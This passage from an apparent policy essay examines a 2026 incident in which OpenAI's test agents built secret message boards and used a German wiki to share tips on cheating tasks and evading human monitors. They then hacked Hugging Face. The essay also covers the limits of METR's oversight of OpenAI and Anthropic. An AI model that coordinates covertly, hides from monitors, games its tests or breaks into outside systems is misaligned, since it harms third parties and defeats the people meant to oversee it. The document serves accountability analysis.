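Mowshowitz rejects the charge of carte blanche but thinks principle 4 goes too far, because companies can't credibly promise not to retaliate and the threat of leaks would do a lot of damage. He would prefer a regulator that could receive such information in confidence. He also distinguishes between punishments that the letter groups together. A company might reasonably dismiss someone who has published its secrets, since it could hardly trust that person with more of them. Suing whistleblowers or blacklisting them across the industry does nothing to restore that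 trust, and he thinks employees can reasonably ask companies to give up at least those two punishments.

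## The Hugging Face incident: what the public learned, when and from whom

The 2024 letter argued in general terms that AI company staff know about dangers the public does not. Later disclosures about a 2026 incident at OpenAI give specific dates for when staff noticed something wrong and when everyone else found out. OpenAI was training and testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. Agents that should have worked in isolation found ways to communicate. In July, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

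### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

Most of the early history comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that could not obtain a file left a note on an internal software service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, and the service became an unauthorised message board. By 26 May some agents had also reached the public internet without permission. Around that time an internal team observed an agent both using the message board and accessing the internet.

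On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and to the agents' improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' heavy use knocked out the service that held the board. On 5 July, staff investigated and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the board. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

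Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, looking for anything that would help them pass a test. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's security staff did not connect the agents with the break-in for another week.

### How the public found out

The public first heard of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, and on 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

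OpenAI's disclosure was quick, and Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that no American law required it. But Hugging Face had found the address of one of OpenAI's internal services in its own investigation, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long.

The early accounts made the attack look small. When Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote to OpenAI on 10 August, his summary of its disclosures attributed the attack to "the AI agent", which had used two models. OpenAI had already disclosed more on 6 August, in a technical talk at the Black Hat security conference. It described unauthorised message boards going back to May and said that agents had continued to compromise its own systems after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

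OpenAI and METR published separate reports on 26 August. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, where the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted this with the "one or two agents" of earlier accounts. Some of the confusion may have been innocent, since a company can run a single model as hundreds of agents at once and people could easily have mistaken two models for two agents.

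Outside researchers then found agent activity that neither report had covered. Reuters journalists Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported on 4 September that a small group searching the internet for signs of stray agents had come across DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. The group included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale. They found more than 15,000 edits by agents, which had used the wiki to trade tips on cheating in their tasks and hiding from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

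SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) puts the number of posts at roughly 17,000, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Senator Richard Blumenthal later wrote of nearly 20,000. According to a timeline by Willison, the posts began on 24 May, and a human moderator noticed them on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. The agents made some 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June and stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst at the start of July.

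The date OpenAI learned of this is still disputed. Two people told Seetharaman and Satter that officials at the company had known for weeks. The researchers suspect that it knew in June, because visitors with links to OpenAI had appeared on the wiki shortly before the agents fell silent. The silence is weak evidence, since a test can also end on schedule, but the visits are harder to explain if OpenAI did not know. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, but it did not say when it had found out.

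Days later, on 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found more websites where agents, seemingly OpenAI's, had acted without authorisation. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described a group of volunteers who had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. This evidence is much weaker because most of the finds consisted of a handful of posts, many lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers usually could not tell which company ran the agents.

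On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour from the previous six months. They accompanied *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the company's voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

The table compares how long the main facts took to become public, counting from the first date given.

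| Fact | When it happened | When it became public | Who revealed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone had broken into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face, the victim | 5 days |
| The attackers were OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | 21 July | OpenAI | 10 days |
| About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack | 8–13 July | 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, evaluators | 49 days |
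| A security alert led staff to the message board | 27 June | 26 August | OpenAI | 60 days |
| Agents used message boards during training | from 12 May | 6 August | OpenAI, at Black Hat | 86 days |
| An internal team saw message-board activity | about 26 May | 26 August | OpenAI | about 92 days |
| Agents took over a German wiki | from 24 May | 4 September | Outside researchers, through Seetharaman and Satter | 103 days |

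The public learned within ten days that an attack had happened and who was behind it, because a victim had noticed and said so. Everything else took between seven and fifteen weeks to come out. DseWiki's moderator had also noticed the agents' posts and deleted many of them, but the link to OpenAI became public only after outside researchers examined the account names and server logs.

### OpenAI's explanations

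OpenAI explains each delay differently. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, the company wrote that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the response on 5 July. But an internal team had seen message-board activity in late May, and the responders on 27 June had identified the board itself. If OpenAI's account is right, some of its staff had information that the people who needed it lacked. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

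The explanation for the days around 20 July is plausible. The 19 July alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, and nothing at first connected it to Hugging Face.

It is harder to explain why OpenAI didn't disclose the wiki episode. A spokesperson told Reuters that the episode was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report about that incident. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI published nothing separately. The company also said that the episode was similar to misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such episodes. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, it wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards". But OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack in July without such a standard.

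Four people told Seetharaman and Satter that some OpenAI investigators had wanted a wider inquiry and had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. Outsiders can't tell who is right, since the four are anonymous and the discussions took place inside the company.

### Six days at OpenAI

An independent investigation might have settled some of this, but OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on a narrower scope. METR described the terms in unusual detail, so its report is a good record of what an outside evaluator can and cannot see.

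The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, up from the two originally planned for the end of July. They first worked with about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out the gaps in this sample, OpenAI invited them back twice in August and supplied a second set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts. The investigators also received the contents of the board and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

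The extra visits improved the findings. Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the message board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was actually an agent's name, and usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the work.

OpenAI fixed the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Blumenthal and other critics described it as a single week, which is wrong formally but close in practice, because virtually all the material dated from 7 July or later. The agreement left out:

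- the message boards that agents had used in training since May;
- the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems;
- the full extent of the security breach;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- whether its investigation and planned remedies were adequate;
- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern.

The wiki story broke nine days after the report came out and showed why it mattered whether there was a wider pattern. METR had noted in a footnote that several OpenAI researchers described a general tendency among these models to improvise message boards since at least May. The investigators had no mandate to follow this up.

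The exclusion of safeguards matters for a similar reason. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, and a monitor tuned to one failure should be good at spotting that failure. METR did not check the claim and had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. The security firm CrowdStrike did validate key findings for OpenAI, but as an expert assisting the company's lawyers.

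The evidence from within the agreed period was also limited. The investigators could not run the internal model behind roughly 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack. This was a sensible safety measure, but it meant nobody outside OpenAI could test how the model behaved under other conditions. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol was the other model in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

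OpenAI also had an agreed right to redact non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report to the company had quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish thirty. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they had marked the removal.

The investigators were pleased with the arrangement overall and praised staff who had answered questions during a busy period. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, called the sharing of 1,300 transcripts "an excellent precedent" in a summary titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigators took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis.

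Critics thought OpenAI had dictated the terms. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared the investigation to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and the investigators have a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said the evaluators depend on the company because "their access is entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and they want to be invited back.

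METR largely concedes Krueger's point. It wrote that it relies on good working relationships with AI companies and worried about deterring them from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. Both the praise and the criticism can be right, because METR had remarkably good access to information about the agents' behaviour but none about OpenAI's own conduct. METR has since had much longer access at Anthropic, while OpenAI in October dismissed a researcher who had been one of METR's contacts there.

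### What officials could find out

Members of Congress began by writing letters, which a company may ignore. OpenAI answered Casar on 31 August. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* reports that OpenAI promised to monitor what its AI systems do more closely. OpenAI mostly referred Casar to what it and others had already published about the facts of the incident.

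Casar (2026) called OpenAI's reply insufficient and listed what was missing. He had asked how many times OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised internet access, and how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised limits. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", but did not describe or count them. Casar sent this second letter on 2 September and learned the answer from the press two days later, when Reuters published the wiki story.

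Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI seven questions on 9 September and asked for answers by 24 September. He requested a list of every case in which agents had escaped containment, and of every website they had used to coordinate. He asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood any information, when it had learned of the other websites, and why it had not disclosed them. He also asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had heard about the breaches, and whether anyone had rejected its recommendations. Two questions concerned GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had released on 3 September while admitting that it was harder to monitor than its predecessors.

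OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. Someone at the company could probably answer most of the questions about past events in an afternoon. Blumenthal quoted an unnamed OpenAI employee who had told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, sent 16 questions of his own the same day and demanded internal records by 1 October, according to the Deccan Chronicle.

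The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has stronger powers. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. It sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies that it did not name, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

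An employee who testifies under such a demand is legally required to answer, which is much safer than volunteering information. But the FTC's authority here covers unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. The agency has an obvious interest in a company that advertises its models as safe while knowing otherwise. It would have more trouble justifying questions about agents that leave each other notes on an internal server, because they have harmed no consumer. The subpoenas also came three months after the attack, when OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside researchers had already told the agency what to look for.

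Fifteen states demanded that evidence about the hack be preserved, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating it, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted.

### Would mandatory reporting be enough?

Many critics concluded that companies should have to report incidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered these events, and proposed expanding them. Blumenthal used his letter to promote mandatory independent audits.

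In October, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, also announced that companies must immediately report incidents and fix them. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces the announcement to an episode in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. If *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from the news page of the software vendor Emergent, is right, the task force has since urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, which would at least give companies less reason to conceal incidents.

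Such rules work only if the company notices an incident and then decides that it counts as one. If they worked perfectly, employees would have less need to warn anyone, because the company would report each incident to regulators with better documents than an employee could safely take.

Suppose a law gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If awareness begins when the first team sees unauthorised communication, around 26 May, OpenAI's report is due around 10 June, a month before the attack. If it begins when the leaders of the incident response understand the incident, on 20 July, the report is due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. OpenAI's explanation that the message board's significance was not apparent to those leaders would support the later date.

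The European Union already has a 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models, and a two-day deadline for the worst. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. European officials may have known before the American public did. The Next Web argues that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of the EU's categories, since it involved neither a clear security breach nor measurable harm. Reports also go to the authorities rather than to the public.

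A better rule would leave less to the company's judgement. For example, a law could require a report whenever an agent writes to someone else's website without permission, even if it does no harm. That would have covered the wiki but not the first message board, which was on OpenAI's own systems and affected no one outside the company. The message board turned out to be the more important warning. A regulator who receives no report also cannot tell whether there was no incident or the company decided that what happened did not count as one.

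An employee who disagrees with that decision can correct it if the law lets them. Legal protection for employees and mandatory reporting work better together than alone. Once a company has a legal duty to report, hiding an incident breaks the law, and ordinary whistleblower protection is strongest for employees who report violations of law.

Still, this incident is not strong evidence that employees would have raised the alarm. As far as the public record shows, nobody at OpenAI warned an outsider before the attack. Fear may be part of the reason, but the on-call staff who looked at the message board in June thought the test could continue. A right to warn could only have helped someone who saw the same evidence and was alarmed.

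### The engineer example

Suppose an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco had noticed in June 2026 that AI agents were communicating with each other without authorisation, and had thought this dangerous because agents that pool their discoveries could do things that no single agent could. But nobody had been hurt, and she knew of no law that anyone was breaking. She had signed a confidentiality agreement, and her colleagues had told her that the tests could go on.

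The engineer is invented, but what she sees is close to what OpenAI's staff saw. In late May, agents had used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face's website, which might have been illegal. The engineer works on another project and has not heard about it.

An employee with a concern in June could take it to her manager, the company's reporting channel, a government agency or a journalist. She has to decide before the July attack proves her right, so a whistleblower law helps her only if it protects her based on what she knows in June.

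## METR inside Anthropic: deep access and redacted evidence

An independent evaluator working inside OpenAI with access to its internal logs could have found the agents' notes without the engineer's help, which might have spared her that decision. Anthropic began to offer such access in the autumn of 2026.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to start at once. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), an essay critical of the plan, quotes the commitment. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

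Evaluators with employee-like access can use internal systems, read documents and interview staff much as an employee could. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), says that the team's access to internal tools nearly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

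### Anthropic's case for evaluators

Anthropic wrote that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything that bears on safety. Some of this information would help malicious actors, and some, such as figures on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see the information and then publish their conclusions, with whatever evidence they are free to share. Anthropic wants them to understand its systems as well as the company does.

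In theory, this could restart the unravelling that secrecy blocks. Of the three labs with risk scores of 1, 5 and 9, the safest cannot publish its test report because the report explains its safeguards. An evaluator could read the report and announce only the score. Outsiders would then judge the two silent labs at 7, so the middle lab would have a reason to invite the evaluator too, and everyone would know that the last lab's score was 9. This would work only if outsiders trusted the evaluator's score and the evaluator were free to announce a bad one.

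The arrangement helped Anthropic find a problem before METR had reported anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It seems that nobody at the company knew about the fourth incident in the spring, and in that case no employee could have warned the public about it then.

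### Eleven weeks of data and interviews

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the fullest account of what deep access can reveal. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps build the next, a company's internal models can pull further ahead of the models outsiders have had time to examine.

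The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, so most of it took place before Anthropic announced the embedded team. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR needed mostly to analyse data.

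METR called the access Anthropic gave it unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes training metrics, the computing power used for each kind of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. But METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), though most Anthropic employees could have tried them.

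Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, which excludes much of what researchers do, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

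Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of tasks varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

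METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It suggested that either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, and stressed that this was a judgement. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but METR treated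 these estimates as very loose evidence.

The result surprised people who follow AI progress closely. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Someone looking only at released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. METR, however, could include models that Anthropic had never released, and it knew when each became available to most employees.

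### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material, in line with the approach to risk assessment METR had published on 14 October. METR reported that it had shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

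Readers can see the benchmark analysis, the range of estimates and some of what staff said in interviews, but not METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. Mowshowitz regrets that omission because the analysis bears directly on what happens next. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

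Anthropic's control over METR's text has varied. In the spring, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) evaluated it under an agreement that let Anthropic edit the summary. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions.

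| METR's work | What it was based on | Anthropic's power over the text | Effect on the published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring pilot, February to March | Material from four companies | Redaction | No missing information mattered to the conclusions, except where METR noted it |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days of access to the model | Review and editing | METR signed off the final text |
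| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto and redaction | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
| Research acceleration, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redaction | Most of the best evidence missing |

Anthropic could have vetoed the whole October review but cut nothing from it, while in November it cut most of the best evidence. This is probably because of what METR had seen, since detailed figures on how a company trains its models are more useful to a rival than criticism of a risk report. If so, companies will tend to redact more when they give evaluators deeper access, and the information gap between a company and its evaluators will close faster than the gap between the company and everyone else.

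METR's right to disclose redactions is still valuable, because outsiders can learn from those disclosures that evidence is missing and that it mattered. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to weigh it.

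Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had proposed a higher standard. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Scientists would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves. Rival companies could copy safety methods that worked. Readers could also tell a good evaluator from a lax one, which is nearly impossible from a verdict alone, and companies would find it harder to pick evaluators who go easy on them.

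Cotra accepted that trade secrets would make some redaction unavoidable. She said a careful reader of METR's Hugging Face report could interpret the incident about as well as she could. Readers of the November assessment could not do the same, and METR conceded that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Two versions of the August risk report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has a redacted public version and a private version that Anthropic shared with METR. According to Brinsa, the public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

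Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

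The public statement was true as a best guess, and Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high counts in its favour. But readers would naturally picture a figure well below 2, and they could not learn how close the estimate was to 2. A fact-checker without access to the private report could not have faulted the statement.

The missing doubt mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its expectations for future models rather than its observations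 of current ones.

Jurkovic and colleagues found a similar difference in Anthropic's account of misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

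An earlier review had reached much the same verdict. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. It objected to the small sample and the framing of a staff survey Anthropic relied on, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

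In each of these reviews, METR accepted that the current risk was low but was less convinced by Anthropic's reasons or safeguards. This matters because a conclusion that depends on models being too weak to do much harm will stop being true as they improve. People who read only the risk reports would have had trouble seeing how much the conclusion depended on that weakness.

### Parliament asks for the full report

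The redactions soon led to a dispute with the British parliament. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic to supply the complete November assessment by 4 December or justify each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White gave one general reason for all the redactions, that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that redacting it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and described this as a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

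Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but pointed out that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne has the stronger argument, because a parliamentary committee does not train AI models. Anthropic's reason for redacting is serious even from a safety point of view, since anything that speeds up its competitors would make the race more dangerous. Anthropic could also reasonably worry that politicians would leak the report, or that other governments would ask for the same, but White makes neither argument in the letter.

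Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should subpoena Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had proposed, to obtain the full assessment and whatever else the company knows. He also praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and would rather have a redacted report than none. A company that expects a subpoena every time it lets evaluators in might stop doing so, which is a good reason to make access compulsory.

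### What the company still controls

Anthropic decides which outsiders examine its models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that the company had declined to submit its then-latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information during the METR assessment, though METR received more than it had expected. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions.

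Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw altogether if it had to meet the standard of independence the law requires of auditors. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but the AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

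METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly to the company. It faulted the risk reports in May, October and November, and reported that Anthropic had miscounted its own survey. Friendship could still affect what an evaluator thinks to ask, which published reports would not show. The objection about staffing is harder to answer, since six people cannot follow everything that happens at a large AI company.

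The most serious weakness is METR's lack of authority. A bank supervisor's powers come from law, so a bank cannot end the supervisor's visit because it dislikes the findings. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei's comparison with banking therefore fits what he would like embedded evaluators to become better than it fits what they are now.

The federal government has made outside audits a shared but still voluntary commitment. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, pledging to work with external auditors or evaluators. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors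 by 31 December.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before they know what standards the auditors should apply. Cotra had warned about this before the companies signed. She argued that an auditor checks claims against a standard, but AI companies' safety claims are vague and nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence first.

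### Whether audits can replace warnings from staff

If audits worked well, employees would have less to warn about. An employee usually knows one part of the company, while METR combined data and interviews from several parts. METR also published figures that an employee could not have disclosed without breaking a confidentiality agreement. Journalists can ask insiders what they fear, but METR could ask for the relevant data and report how well it supported those fears.

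Audits cannot entirely replace employees' warnings, because evaluators have to know what to ask for. A researcher mentioned to METR that researchers used to skip experiments that took too long to set up. METR could have read every training metric without learning this. An employee may also know which test result managers argued over, or which database nobody offered to the evaluators.

How freely staff speak to an evaluator depends on the rules for interviews. If the company chooses or approves the interviewees, the evaluator may not meet the staff with the most troubling information, and if a manager sits in, those staff may say little. Even private interviews offer limited anonymity when an evaluator holds only about fifteen, because a company that knows who took part can often guess who made a particular remark. OpenAI dismissed one of METR's contacts in October, which gives employees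 elsewhere a reason to be careful.

A company that wants candid interviews could let evaluators choose whom to meet, without telling managers, and could promise in writing that nothing said to an evaluator would breach a confidentiality agreement. The evaluators would then resemble the independent expert organisation proposed in the 2024 letter, to which employees could take their concerns. But Saunders wanted an organisation that the company could not pressure, and a company can pressure evaluators by threatening to end their access.

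Evaluators may need protection too. An embedded evaluator who discovers something alarming faces much the same dilemma as an employee, because an agreement with the company limits what the evaluator may publish. An evaluator the company does not pay might have trouble qualifying for whistleblower protection, even under a law that covers contractors.

The engineer at OpenAI would have been better off with evaluators on site. In June she could have told them that agents were communicating, and they could have asked for the contents of the message board and found the notes going back to May. They might also have spoken to the team she had never met that noticed the board in late May. But on terms like Anthropic's, OpenAI could have declined the request or redacted the finding. The evaluators might also have had no mandate to look, as in METR's six days at OpenAI. The engineer would then have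 had to decide whether to tell a regulator or a journalist, and whether she could afford to lose her job.

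## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

Evaluators such as METR learn much of what they know from a company's own staff. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says the three researchers mishandled sensitive information, while they say they were doing their jobs.

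### How the dispute unfolded

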